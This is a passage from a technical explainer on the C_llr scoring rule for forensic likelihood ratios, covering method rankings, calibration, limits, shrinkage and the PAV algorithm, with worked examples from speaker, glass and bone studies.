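Exaggerating the LR also adds less to the cost when the evidence is strong. Multiplying the LR by 16 adds 1.09 bits to the average cost if the correct LR is 1, 0.50 bits if it is 4, and only 0.03 bits if it is 100. Once the reported LR is far above the correct value, each further doubling adds a number of bits about equal to the probability that the evidence is misleading, which is 1 in 101 when the correct LR is 100.

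For some users, however, the difference between 100 and 1,600 is large. Someone with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 would arrive at a probability of 9% with the first LR and 62% with the second. C_llr does little to detect this fault because it averages over comparisons at even prior odds, where both LRs lead to near certainty.

### Honesty and diligence

Brümmer uses a weather forecaster to illustrate two incentives that a proper scoring rule creates. The first is to be honest. A forecaster who knows he will be scored this way expects the lowest penalty if he reports the probability he actually calculated, as in the earlier example of a 70% chance of rain.

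The same reasoning applies to a forecaster whom nobody scores. Brümmer imagines one who cares about the people who plan their day around her forecasts. If she expects them to act on her figure as if it were correct, she does best for them by reporting what she believes. Wanting a good score would lead her to report the same figure, because every proper scoring rule can be read as the cost of the decisions someone would make by trusting the reported probability.

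A forecaster who reported the season's average rainfall every day would be honest and well calibrated, but nearly useless. The equivalent for LRs is a method that always reports 1. Brümmer's second incentive, diligence, is that the forecaster can expect a lower penalty from a probability that also takes the sensor readings into account.

In the formula for the expected C_llr, a diligent laboratory reduces the loss from missing information by raising the mutual information, and an honest one keeps the divergence down. Brümmer shows that the loss from missing information cannot exceed the user's initial uncertainty of 1 bit, whereas the divergence has no limit. A lazy but well-calibrated laboratory therefore scores 1 at worst, while one with excellent measurements can score far above 1 if it misstates the strength of its evidence.

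An honest forecaster can still report inflated figures, because he calculates his expected penalty from his own beliefs. If he wrongly believes that his model is accurate, he will expect those figures to score best, and the rule gives him no reason to change them before a test. He can discover the mistake only from the test results.

### Why more information never raises the expected cost

Someone who has correct LRs for one piece of evidence can ignore a second piece and keep the same expected cost. The correct LR for both pieces together has the lowest expected cost of any LR they could report, including the old one, so taking the second piece into account correctly cannot raise the expected cost. The expected cost stays the same only if the new evidence never changes the LR.

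The evidence with an LR of 4 gives H1 a probability of 80% at even prior odds and has an average cost of 0.72 bits. Suppose a further measurement raises this probability to 95% two thirds of the time and lowers it to 50% one third of the time. The average probability is still 80%, because correctly weighed evidence does not change the probability on average. The average cost is 0.29 bits at 95% and 1 bit at 50%. Weighted by how often each result occurs, this comes to 0.52 bits, which is 0.20 bits less than without the measurement.

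One third of the time, the extra measurement leaves the user less certain. It still helps on average because the gains in the other two thirds of cases outweigh these losses.

### Vergeer's ranking of forensic methods

This argument lets us rank types of method without testing them. In *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems*, Vergeer (2026) ranks them for the usual forensic task of comparing a trace, such as a glass fragment from a suspect's clothing, with a known reference, such as a broken window. The results hold for all strictly proper scoring rules, including the logarithmic one.

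Vergeer sorts methods by two design choices. The first is what the method treats as the evidence. A feature-based method models the measurements themselves, such as the concentrations of several chemical elements in each piece of glass. A score-based method first reduces the two sets of measurements to a single number, such as the distance between them, and models only that number. Methods that use "anchored" scores fall between these two, because they also take account of the actual measurement on one of the two items.

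The other choice is how to treat the reference. A specific-source method models this particular window from measurements on it, while a common-source method treats it as a random draw from a population of windows.

Each reduction discards information, so the methods can be partially ranked. With the same kind of source model, features do at least as well as anchored scores, which do at least as well as plain scores, which do at least as well as no evidence. With the same kind of evidence, specific-source methods do at least as well as common-source ones. The ranking does not determine, for example, whether a common-source method using features does better than a specific-source method using scores.

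The highest-ranking methods also tend to need the most data. Vergeer estimates, partly from personal experience, how much effort a laboratory needs to report LRs between about 1/100 and 1,000.

| Type of method | New measurements in each case | Background data, reusable across cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specific source, features | So many that it is "virtually impossible" if several features vary | Samples from other sources |
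| Specific source, anchored score | About 100 objects from the reference source | About 1,000 traces |
| Specific source, plain score | About 100 pairs of objects from the reference source | About 20 traces |
| Common source, features | About 3 each on trace and reference, for a single feature | About 20 sources per population, for a single feature |
| Common source, anchored score | One each on trace and reference | 5,000 sources or more |
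| Common source, plain score | One each on trace and reference | About 220 objects |

Vergeer considers feature-based common-source methods the best compromise because they lose little information and laboratories can use the same background data in many cases. But the methods' requirements grow quickly with the number of features, so laboratories have to reduce the data in some way when there are many.

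The ranking is relevant to a dispute about whether courts should accept score-based LRs. A plain distance captures similarity but may leave out typicality. A pair of common glass fragments and a pair of very unusual ones can have the same distance score, so the method gives both pairs the same LR. Critics, including the statisticians Neumann and Ausdemore, concluded that forensic scientists should not use such methods. Vergeer replies that a well-calibrated score still improves on the prior odds when averaged over many cases, though a feature-based method would improve on them more.

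### The same ranking without scoring rules

Boonstra, Meester and Slooten (2024), in *Common or specific source, features or scores*, agree with Vergeer's conclusion but regard scoring rules as an indirect way to reach it. They prove directly that more information leads to better decisions on average. Their simplest case has two possible actions, one suited to H1 and one suited to H2. The right action incurs no loss. Taking the H2 action when H1 is true incurs a loss of 1, and taking the H1 action when H2 is true incurs a loss of γ.

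Acting on H1 has the lower expected cost if the odds of H1 are at least γ. Suppose the prior odds r are below γ. Without further evidence, the decision-maker acts on H2 and expects a cost of P(H1), the prior probability that H1 is true. New evidence changes the action only if its LR is at least γ/r.

Let s be the probability of such a large LR when H1 is true. The change of action then saves P(H1) × s on average. When H2 is true, such a large LR has a probability of at most s × r/γ, because evidence with an LR of t or more is at least t times as common under H1 as under H2. The change of action therefore adds at most

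P(H2) × γ × s × r/γ = P(H2) × r × s = P(H1) × s

The last step holds because r is P(H1)/P(H2). The added cost is no greater than the saving, so the evidence cannot make the decision worse on average. Boonstra and colleagues extend the proof to any number of hypotheses and actions, and to any costs.

They also argue that Vergeer's types all address the same question with different amounts of information, and so are not different systems. They point out that practically every method discards some information. For example, an older DNA kit examined 10 places on the genome, and a newer one examines 13 more. An LR from the older kit uses less information than the newer kit could provide, but nobody would call it wrong for that reason.

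This argument does not justify calculating several LRs from different parts of the data and reporting only the strongest. Each LR might be correct for the data behind it, but an expert who always picked the strongest would overstate the evidence.

### When more data makes the score worse

Vergeer's ranking assumes that all the methods are well calibrated. Vergeer warns that without good calibration, even the top-ranked type of method can do worse than the prior odds alone. Score-based methods have an advantage here because modeling the distribution of one number is much easier than modeling the distribution of many.

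Morrison and colleagues, for example, calculated LRs for "male" against "female" from the upper arm bones of 36 men and 48 women, using the diameter of the bone's head alone or together with the breadth of its lower end. They tested each bone with a model fitted to all the others. Linear discriminant analysis assumes bell-shaped distributions with the same spread for both sexes, while quadratic discriminant analysis gives each sex its own spread.

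| Model | C_llr, head diameter only | C_llr, both measurements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.300 | 0.341 |
| Logistic regression | 0.306 | 0.349 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 0.321 | 0.339 |

Adding the second measurement raised C_llr in all three models. The theorem concerns correct LRs, so this result does not contradict it. Here the researchers had to estimate the distributions from a small collection, and the breadth measurements violated the assumptions of every model. With both measurements, the models produced some large LRs in favour of the wrong sex, and the penalties for these outweighed the benefit of the extra information. The differences and the data set are both small, and the researchers caution against drawing general conclusions from these figures.

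Boonstra and colleagues accept that, in practice, an accurate model of simplified data may be preferable to a flawed model of the full data. Vergeer's ranking therefore shows what each type of method could achieve with perfect modelling, and a laboratory choosing between methods still needs to test their actual performance.

### Averages and single cases

These results concern averages, and in a single case the better method can easily receive the higher penalty. Morrison and colleagues calculate LRs in favour of "male" for one male bone, using only head diameter. The LR is 4.22 with quadratic discriminant analysis, 3.23 with linear discriminant analysis and 2.26 with logistic regression, and the penalties are 0.31, 0.39 and 0.53 bits respectively. The quadratic model has the lowest penalty for this bone but the highest C_llr of the three over the whole collection.

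Extra information can also mislead in a single case. Boonstra and colleagues simulated 10,000 DNA comparisons to distinguish full siblings from unrelated people. They began with a crude score, the number of gene variants two people shared at 10 places on the genome. Then they calculated LRs from the full profiles at those places, from profiles at 15 places, and from profiles that included the parents of one of the two people. With each addition the LRs tended to move towards the truth, but in some comparisons they moved away.

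Correct LRs limit how often this can happen. If H2 is true, the probability of an LR of t or more is at most 1/t, because evidence with such an LR is at least t times as probable under H1 as under H2, and the probabilities under H1 cannot add up to more than 1. Boonstra and colleagues apply the same limit to the factor by which additional data changes an LR. For example, if H2 is true, the probability that new data will multiply the LR by 100 or more is at most 1/100.

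Vergeer concludes that an evaluator should judge a method over the whole series of cases it is meant for, because an average over a few cases depends too much on luck.

### A contest can reward exaggeration

A laboratory has an incentive to be honest if it wants the lowest expected C_llr. One that cares only about finishing first in a public evaluation may improve its chances by exaggerating the strength of its evidence.

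Suppose two laboratories examine the same evidence, whose correct LR is always either 100 or 1/100. On average, the evidence supports the wrong hypothesis in one of every 101 comparisons. The first laboratory reports the correct LRs, while the second overstates their strength by a factor of 16, reporting 1,600 or 1/1,600. The expected C_llr is 0.080 for the first laboratory and 0.106 for the second. Lower values are better, so the first laboratory performs better.

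In a test with 25 comparisons of each kind, there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 LRs is misleading. In that case the second laboratory wins, with a C_llr of 0.001 against 0.014, even though it reported LRs that it knew to be wrong. If even one LR is misleading, it loses, but the margin doesn't matter to a laboratory that gets no credit for second place.

A longer test removes most of this advantage. With 500 comparisons of each kind, the second laboratory can win only if at most three LRs are misleading. The expected number is about ten, and the chance of three or fewer is about 1%.

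## Perfect, uninformative and misleading methods

A method scores a C_llr of exactly 0 only if it reports an infinite LR whenever H1 is true and an LR of 0 whenever H2 is true. Finite LRs can come close. For example, a method that always reports an LR of 1,000 when H1 is true and 1/1,000 when H2 is true scores 0.0014. If all the LRs are correct and equally strong, the score falls below 0.01 once they reach about 144 when H1 is true and 1/144 when H2 is true.

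A score of 0.0014 from LRs of 1,000 is still slightly suspicious. If those LRs are the right size, they support the false hypothesis once in every 1,001 comparisons. The penalty for that failure is almost 10 bits, about seven times the total for the thousand successes, so the expected C_llr is 0.011. A test with 100 comparisons has a 90% chance of containing no such failure, in which case the method scores 0.0014 by luck. If the method is still always right after 100,000 comparisons, luck is no longer a plausible explanation, and the method's LRs are too weak.

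### Saying nothing and guessing

A method that always reports an LR of 1 leaves its users' prior odds unchanged and has a C_llr of exactly 1 on every test.

Guessing scores worse than always reporting an LR of 1. Suppose a method flips a coin to choose between an LR of 10 and an LR of 1/10. Its penalty is 0.14 bits when it supports the true hypothesis and 3.46 bits when it supports the false one, and each happens half the time, so the average is 1.80. A method that always reports 10 also scores 1.80, because it gets the smaller penalty whenever H1 is true and the larger one whenever H2 is true.

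For guesses of any strength L, the expected score is ½ log2(2 + L + 1/L).

| Strength of the guess | Expected C_llr |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1.80 |
| 100 | 3.34 |
| 1,000 | 4.98 |

All of these methods are equally ignorant, and the score rises only because the stronger guesses do more damage to anyone who believes them.

A method that scores 1 can still be informative. If the correct LR is always 4 or 1/4, a method that exaggerates these to 27 and 1/27 also has an expected C_llr of about 1.

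### Scores above 1

van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, define calibration by the condition that "the LR of the LR is the LR". To see what this means, collect all the comparisons for which a method reported an LR of 20. If the method is well calibrated, that report occurs 20 times as often when H1 is true as when H2 is true. The report is then itself a piece of evidence, and its correct LR is its face value.

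A method that always reports an LR of 1 has a C_llr of exactly 1. Since the correct LR has the lowest expected cost, replacing every LR from a calibrated method with 1 cannot lower the expected C_llr. A calibrated method therefore has an expected C_llr of at most 1, and reaches 1 only if it always reports an LR of 1.

Brümmer and de Villiers call the method that always reports 1 the "default system". They note that sufficiently well-calibrated LRs never lead to worse decisions than the default system, whatever the user's prior odds and costs.

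The calibration condition also implies that a method's LRs average exactly 1 when H2 is true, which is easy to check by hand. In the earlier example with three grades of resemblance, the correct LRs were 6, 1 and 1/6, and different-speaker pairs received those grades with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The average is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1. For the method that reported the cubes of those LRs, the average is about 22. This check works poorly on a small test, because rare, very large LRs can dominate the average.

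A calibrated method can also score above 1 by chance in a small test. If its LRs are always 4 or 1/4, its expected C_llr is 0.72. With five comparisons of each kind, it scores above 1 if four or more of the ten LRs are misleading, which happens 12% of the time. With 50 of each kind, the chance is less than one in a thousand. A score above 1 is therefore strong evidence of bad calibration only if the test is large enough to make such a score unlikely by chance.

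A method can score below 1 and still be badly calibrated. If the evidence could remove 0.9 of the user's initial 1 bit of uncertainty, bad calibration can add almost 0.9 bits to the score before it reaches 1. In *Gaussian Mixture Models of Between-Source Variation for Likelihood Ratio Computation*, Franco-Pedroso, Ramos and Gonzalez-Rodriguez (2016) compared car paints from 36 sources by seven organic components. A widely used method scored 0.28. Recalibrating its LRs with the PAV algorithm, without changing their order, would have lowered the score to 0.10, so nearly two thirds of the penalty came from LRs of the wrong size.

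The fault was in how the method modelled the variation between paints. The paints form separate clusters, but the method placed a scaled-down copy of the whole collection's spread around each paint, which assigned too much probability to the empty regions between clusters. When Franco-Pedroso and colleagues instead fitted a few bell-shaped distributions to the clusters, C_llr fell to 0.18, although recalibration could still have halved it.

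### One wrong certainty

If a method reports an LR of 0 when H1 is true, the penalty is infinite. C_llr is an average of the penalties, so a single infinite penalty makes it infinite, even if the method was right in every other comparison.

This is harsh, but there is a good reason for it. An LR of 0 turns any prior odds into posterior odds of 0, and no finite LR from later evidence can raise them again. Test data cannot justify that much confidence. For example, 1,000 different-speaker pairs might contain no resemblance as close as the one in the case at hand. If such a resemblance occurs in one pair in 2,000, a collection of this size still has a 61% chance of containing none, so an examiner cannot conclude from its absence that it never occurs.

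Sometimes the certainty comes only from computer arithmetic. Morrison and Poh, in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence*, used data from 51,040 comparisons of glass fragments from different sources. In 41,108 of them, the calculated value was smaller than the smallest number the original software could store. Those values at least favoured the correct hypothesis. But if software rounds such a value to zero when H1 is true, C_llr becomes infinite.

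The complaint against the rule is that one comparison can decide the result, and it applies to finite LRs as well. If a test has 100 comparisons of each kind and a C_llr of 0.10, changing one H1-true LR from a strong correct value to 10^−40 raises its penalty to 133 bits and C_llr to 0.76. The cause might be a real weakness in the method or just a mislabelled recording. If failures of this kind occur in one H1-true comparison out of 200, the test has a 39% chance of containing at least one, so two laboratories could test the same method and reach opposite conclusions.

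van Lierop and colleagues list the strong penalty for highly misleading LRs among the advantages of C_llr and its unreliability in small tests among the drawbacks. The complaint is really about the combination. A single disastrous LR deserves attention, but the size of its penalty says little about how often such disasters happen. An evaluator who finds one should look at that comparison before drawing conclusions from the average.

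### Limits on the reported LR

A laboratory can avoid most of this trouble by not reporting LRs that its data cannot support. Very strong LRs usually come from the tail of a fitted distribution, where there are few or no observations. As Morrison and Poh explain, small changes in the sample can greatly alter the estimated probability there.

In 2016 Peter Vergeer and four colleagues proposed setting upper and lower limits from the test results themselves. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *lir.algorithms.bayeserror module* implements their procedure. Any LR beyond a limit is replaced by the limit. (LRs of 0 and infinity need special treatment during the calculation, and the software by default substitutes 10^−9 and 10^9 for them.)

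The procedure finds the strongest LR at which the method would still be useful if the test had included one more bad result. Consider a user whose prior odds and costs are such that they should act on H1 only if the LR is at least t, where t is above 1. Without the method, this user would never act on H1 and would miss every comparison in which H1 is true. Call the cost of that 1. With the method, the cost is

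(share of H1-true LRs below t) + t × (share of H2-true LRs at or above t)

The factor t appears because someone who requires an LR of t before acting on H1 considers wrongly acting on H1 t times as serious as failing to act on H1 when it is true. Before calculating the shares, the evaluator adds to each class an imaginary misleading LR that leads to the wrong decision. The upper limit is the largest t for which the cost stays below 1. The lower limit follows from the same argument with the hypotheses swapped.

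If a method separates N comparisons of each kind without error, each share is 1/(N + 1) with the imaginary results included, and the total cost is (1 + t)/(N + 1). This is below 1 only if t is below N. An error-free test with 100 comparisons of each kind therefore supports LRs from 1/100 to 100, however far apart the two groups of LRs lie.

The upper limit depends mainly on the number of H2-true comparisons, since only those could reveal a false LR in favour of H1. With 100 H1-true and 10,000 H2-true comparisons, a flawless test gives limits of about 1/101 and 9,900. The upper limit may be too generous when the 10,000 pairs reuse the same recordings, because the pairs are then not independent. For this reason, Morrison and Poh count speakers instead of pairs in their procedures.

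Limits also make C_llr more stable. In the test above, a misleading LR of 10^−40 added 0.66 to the score. With a lower limit of 1/100, the penalty for the same failure would be 6.7 bits, which would add only 0.03.

A drawback of the procedure is that every LR beyond a limit becomes the same number, so the method stops distinguishing between strong and overwhelming evidence. Morrison and Poh call this a "cliff-edge effect". The *lir.algorithms.invariance_bounds* module in the Netherlands Forensic Institute's software also offers a newer way to choose limits, which Ivo Alberink and colleagues proposed in 2025.

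### Shrinking LRs towards 1

Shrinkage weakens all LRs gradually instead of cutting off the extremes. Morrison and Poh do this with a modified form of logistic regression. At every score in the training data, they add two imaginary observations, one labelled H1-true and the other H2-true. These favour neither hypothesis, so they flatten the fitted line and pull the log LRs towards 0. Their total weight is fixed in advance, and in the published tests it equals that of five real observations. Their effect therefore shrinks as the training set grows, from large with ten real observations to very small with thousands.

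They also tested a Bayesian procedure that allows for uncertainty about the mean and spread of each distribution. With little data, this widens the distributions, which usually weakens the LRs.

One of their examples comes from a real case. The caller on a mobile phone recording was one of two sisters, and the examiners had five recordings of each sister made on the same phone. H1 was that the elder sister was the caller, and H2 that it was the younger. The table gives the LR for the disputed recording and the strongest LR for any of the ten known recordings. Each known recording was tested with a model fitted to the others. The last column gives the C_llr calculated from the ten published LRs.

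| Procedure | Disputed recording | Strongest LR, known recordings | C_llr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two bell curves of equal width | 6 × 10^−19 | 3 × 10^40 | 0.00 |
| Bayesian | 1/2,439 | 4,876 | 0.01 |
| Bell curves with empirical limits | 1/5 | 5 | 0.26 |
| Shrunk logistic regression | 1/4.6 | 1/26.6 | 0.33 |

All four procedures favour the correct sister in all ten known recordings, and all favour the younger sister as the caller. C_llr therefore gives better scores to the procedures with more extreme LRs. The first procedure gets an almost perfect score for LRs that are too extreme to justify with ten recordings, because this small test included no recording for which they favoured the wrong sister.

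Larger tests give a fairer picture. The table below gives their C_llr values for three kinds of evidence, with two systems each for voices and faces. The first two columns of figures use bell curves of equal width, without and with limits. The other two use logistic regression, without and with shrinkage.

| Evidence | Bell curves | With limits | Logistic regression | With shrinkage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
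| Voices, first system | 0.410 | 0.412 | 0.413 | 0.430 |
| Voices, second system | 0.357 | 0.361 | 0.261 | 0.290 |
| Faces, first system | 0.220 | 0.206 | 0.169 | 0.181 |
| Faces, second system | 0.167 | 0.143 | 0.104 | 0.115 |
| Glass | 0.391 | 0.389 | 0.021 | 0.104 |

The limits helped with faces, where the bell curves fitted badly and produced some extreme LRs, but made little difference with voices. Shrinkage raised C_llr in every row, and fivefold for glass. Morrison and Poh suspect that they shrank the glass LRs too much.

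They nevertheless prefer shrunk logistic regression, especially when data are scarce. They argue that C_llr gives no credit for avoiding overstatement, and that a forensic laboratory may reasonably accept a somewhat worse score to make overstatement less likely. They did not try to design a measure that includes this preference, and they acknowledge the danger of inventing one that favours the procedure its inventor already liked.

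The amount of shrinkage therefore lacks a firm basis. Morrison and Poh admit that their weight of five was essentially arbitrary and, in hindsight, perhaps too high. They advise laboratories to choose the weight before looking at the data and not to change it afterwards. Following their own advice, they did not rerun their experiments with a smaller weight.

### Between 0 and 1

Useful methods usually score between 0 and 1. There is no general way to convert these scores to error rates, but van Leeuwen and Brümmer found a conversion for calibrated methods whose log LRs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

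Let x be the natural logarithm of the LR, and let f1(x) and f2(x) be its distributions when H1 and H2 are true. Calibration requires

f1(x) = e^x × f2(x)

If f2 is a bell curve with mean m and variance v, multiplying it by e^x gives a bell curve with mean m + v and the same variance, scaled by the constant e^(m + v/2). Probabilities must add up to 1, so this constant must be 1 and m = −v/2. The log LRs therefore have mean −v/2 when H2 is true and +v/2 when H1 is true, so v alone determines both distributions.

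It also determines the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally frequent. By symmetry, that threshold is x = 0, an LR of 1. If s is the standard deviation (the square root of v), each curve's mean lies s/2 standard deviations from the threshold, and the equal error rate is the area under each curve on the wrong side of the threshold.

C_llr is the average of log2(1 + e^−x) over the H1-true curve. The H2-true curve gives the same average. The average has no simple formula, but numerical integration gives the following values.

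| Standard deviation of the log LR | Median LR when H1 is true | Equal error rate | C_llr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.6 | 31% | 0.84 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 16% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 90 | 6.7% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 2,980 | 2.3% | 0.09 |

In this model, a method with a C_llr of 0.5 favours the right hypothesis about five times out of six, which is better than the score may suggest. A method with an equal error rate of 6.7% and a C_llr of 0.5 is probably poorly calibrated, since with good calibration the same discrimination could give a C_llr of about 0.24.

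van Leeuwen and Brümmer checked the relation on 25 sets of speaker comparisons, with recordings that ranged from five seconds of speech to one side of a whole telephone conversation. The equal error rates ran from 2.9% to 26%. The C_llr calculated from the equal error rate typically differed by only 0.006, or about 2%, from the best value that recalibration could achieve. Their recogniser suited the model unusually well, though. They note that scores from earlier kinds of system looked less Gaussian, and they do not recommend the assumption as a general basis for calibration.

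Without the Gaussian assumption, the same equal error rate can correspond to a different C_llr. A calibrated method that reports only two LRs, 14 and 1/14, and is wrong 6.7% of the time has a C_llr of 0.35, compared with 0.24 for the Gaussian method with the same error rate at a threshold of 1. The Gaussian method's errors tend to have LRs close to 1, so the user can see that the evidence is weak, whereas the two-value method's wrong LRs are as strong as its correct ones.

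## Separating poor discrimination from poor calibration

Two methods can both have a C_llr of 0.93 and need different repairs. The method from the earlier example always favours the right hypothesis but never reports an LR stronger than 1.1 or 1/1.1. Its evidence is excellent but its LRs are too weak, so the laboratory only has to report stronger ones. A second method reports LRs of 1.86 or 1/1.86 and favours the right hypothesis in 65% of comparisons, which is how often correct LRs of that size should do so. Its LRs are already right for its weak evidence, so only better recordings or measurements would help.

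In theory, the divergence term in the expected C_llr separates poor discrimination from poor calibration, but computing it requires the true distributions of the evidence. Brümmer instead uses the lowest C_llr that the laboratory could have achieved by rescaling its LRs without changing their order. A tester can calculate this minimum from the results alone, using the pool adjacent violators (PAV) algorithm to find the best rescaling.

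### The PAV algorithm

Statisticians published the algorithm in 1955, long before anyone applied it to LRs. It has four steps:

1. Sort the comparisons by reported LR, from lowest to highest. Comparisons with the same LR form one group.
2. For each group, find the share of comparisons in which H1 is true.
3. These shares should never fall as the LR rises. Wherever a group has a higher share than the next one, merge the two and find the share for the merged group. Repeat until no share is higher than the next.
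4. Give each group a new LR. This is the fraction of all H1-true comparisons that the group contains, divided by the fraction of all H2-true comparisons that it contains.

One variant of the earlier eight-comparison test had a badly misleading LR. Its LRs were 100, 10, 2 and 1/100 when H1 was true, and 1/100, 1/10, 1/2 and 2 when H2 was true. The table shows what PAV does with them.

| Reported LR | Truth | Share of H1 at first | Share after merging | New LR |
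| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/100 | one H1, one H2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 1/10 | H2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | H2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 2 | one H1, one H2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | H1 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| 100 | H1 | 1 | 1 | infinite |

The first share, 1/2, is higher than the second, 0, so the algorithm merges those two groups into one with a share of 1/3. That is still higher than the third share, so the third group is added and the share drops to 1/4. The remaining shares rise from there, so the algorithm stops. The merged group contains one of the four H1-true comparisons and three of the four H2-true ones, so its new LR is 1/4 divided by 3/4, or 1/3.

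Step 4 uses fractions of each class because the classes may differ in size. In the six-comparison test used to introduce the formula, the reported LR of 3 occurred in one of two H1-true comparisons and one of four H2-true comparisons. H1 is true in half of the comparisons with that LR, but their new LR is 1/2 divided by 1/4, which is 2. *Consistency Metrics for LR-Systems* (Klomp, 2024) describes a shortcut that converts the share p of H1-true comparisons into an LR of p/(1 − p), which gives the same result only if the two classes are equally large.

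The infinite LRs at the top of the table incur no penalty because their groups contain no H2-true comparisons, but these LRs are unsuitable for casework.

### Splitting the score

C_llr-min is the C_llr of the new LRs and measures discrimination. C_llr-cal is the original C_llr minus C_llr-min and measures calibration. *Assessing LR system performance*, a Netherlands Forensic Institute guide to its software, uses "calibration" only for the process of adjusting LRs and calls the quality that C_llr-cal measures "consistency".

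The next table splits the score for the original eight comparisons and for each of the variants examined earlier.

| LRs | C_llr | C_llr-min | C_llr-cal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original eight | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 100 and 1/100 become a million and a millionth | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| The correct 2 and 1/2 become 10 and 1/10 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| The misleading 1/2 becomes 1/100 | 1.21 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
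| Every LR is 1.1 or 1/1.1, always on the right side | 0.93 | 0 | 0.93 |

(The parts in the fourth row add up to 1.22 only because of rounding.)

In the original test, PAV changes the four LRs of 2 and 1/2 to 1, because each of these values occurs once under each hypothesis. The other four become 0 or infinity. Each hypothesis then has two penalties of 1 bit and two of 0, so C_llr-min is 0.50.

The fourth row shows that the two parts are not independent. Changing a misleading likelihood ratio from 1/2 to 1/100 mostly increases C_llr-cal, but it also moves an H1-true comparison below two H2-true ones, which raises C_llr-min from 0.50 to 0.66.

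In the third row, C_llr-cal nearly triples although the method has improved. Strengthening the correct LRs of 2 and 1/2 separates them from the misleading LRs that had the same values. This lowers C_llr-min by more than it lowers C_llr, so C_llr-cal, the difference between the two, rises. A rise in C_llr-cal between two versions of a method therefore doesn't prove that its users are worse off, because they are affected by the total C_llr.

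The car-paint study described earlier shows how the split can guide a laboratory. C_llr-min was almost the same for the old and new models, so nearly all of the improvement in C_llr came from better calibration. Brümmer used the split in a similar way in speaker recognition, including for systems that he and his colleagues submitted to NIST's evaluations in 2005, 2006 and 2008.

C_llr-min cannot exceed 1, because setting every LR to 1 is one of the rescalings available to PAV. It cannot exceed C_llr either, because leaving the LRs unchanged is another. If a method has a C_llr of 1.4, at least 0.4 of that must be C_llr-cal.

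C_llr-min depends only on the order, so a tester can also compute it for raw scores before converting them into LRs. Any conversion that keeps the order and creates no ties leaves it unchanged. Shrinking LRs towards 1 therefore does not change C_llr-min, but imposing limits on them can raise it, because limits create ties.

### One rescaling for every scoring rule

Brümmer and du Preez (2013) prove in *The PAV Algorithm Optimizes Binary Proper Scoring Rules* that the same PAV output minimises every regular binary proper scoring rule. Choosing the logarithmic penalty over another of these rules therefore does not affect which LRs count as well calibrated.

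A rule of this kind is a weighted mixture of the costs of yes-or-no decisions. Let q be the probability that the user gives to H1, and let ρ(η) be the weight that the rule places on decisions with threshold η, where the user acts on H1 only if q is at least η. The penalties are

- if H1 is true: ∫ ρ(η)/η dη, from q to 1
- if H2 is true: ∫ ρ(η)/(1 − η) dη, from 0 to q

With equal weight on all thresholds, the integrals are −ln q and −ln(1 − q), which are the two cases of the logarithmic penalty. Weights proportional to η(1 − η) give the squared-distance penalty. If all the weight is on one threshold, the rule counts the errors at that threshold, each multiplied by its cost.

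An example with two neighbouring groups shows why the theorem holds. Suppose H1 is true in half of the first group and in none of the second. Under a proper scoring rule, the average penalty is lowest when the reported probability equals the observed share, so the best values would be 1/2 and 0. These values are not permitted, because the second group has the higher LRs and must not receive a lower probability than the first. With any permitted pair, such as 0.2 and 0.4, raising the first value brings it closer to 1/2 and lowering the second brings it closer to 0, so neither change increases the penalty. The two values can therefore be moved toward each other until they are equal. The best single value for the merged group is then its observed share, whichever proper rule the tester uses.

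Earlier proofs covered the logarithmic rule and other convex rules, whose penalty curves never bend downwards. An error count is not convex, because it jumps at its threshold. Brümmer and du Preez needed only the weaker property that moving the reported probability further from the observed share, in either direction, never lowers the average penalty.

The LRs from PAV are optimal at any prior odds, unlike those from simpler rescalings. For example, when an engineer fits a straight line to the scores, as in logistic regression, the best line depends on both the scoring rule and the prior.

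### The crocodile

If the split did not have to keep the LRs in order, it would fail as Brümmer's first attempt did. In a test where all the LRs differ, the whole of C_llr would count as bad calibration, even if the LRs were random. Keeping the order prevents this and preserves the meaning of the scale, on which higher values favour H1.

A fable in the preface to Brümmer's thesis can illustrate a drawback of this requirement. A monkey wants to reach some fruit trees across a river and asks the local animals whether it is safe to swim. The frog always says "no", the fish always says "yes", and the turtle never knows. The crocodile, which wants to eat the monkey, denies being a crocodile and says that the only other crossing is more than three days' walk upstream. The monkey goes downstream and soon finds a branch across the river.

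Each animal represents a kind of method. The table assumes that the frog, fish and crocodile all use LRs of 10 or 1/10.

| Animal | LRs | C_llr | C_llr-min | C_llr-cal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turtle | always 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| Frog | always 1/10 | 1.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Fish | always 10 | 1.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Crocodile | 1/10 if H1 is true, 10 if H2 is true | 3.46 | 1 | 2.46 |

The crocodile's answers contain all the information the monkey needs, because inverting them always gives the right answer. But PAV cannot invert them, because it must preserve the order of the LRs. The group with the lower LR has a share of 1 and the group with the higher LR has a share of 0, so PAV merges the two groups and assigns an LR of 1. C_llr-min is therefore 1, the same as for the frog, whose answers contain no information.

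The theoretical divergence does not have this problem. Brümmer notes that swapping a good recogniser's two output probabilities destroys no information, so the whole loss counts as bad calibration. In practice, a tester who saw a C_llr of 3.46 and found every LR misleading would suspect swapped labels or a sign error in the software. Allowing PAV to reverse the order would catch such mistakes, but it would also give random scores a second way to look informative.

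The problem also occurs, less obviously, when both very high and very low scores favour H1, as in Gherardi's simulation with the parabola. No order-preserving conversion can use all the information in such scores. A different conversion could therefore remove some of the loss that C_llr-min counts as poor discrimination.

### Small tests flatter C_llr-min

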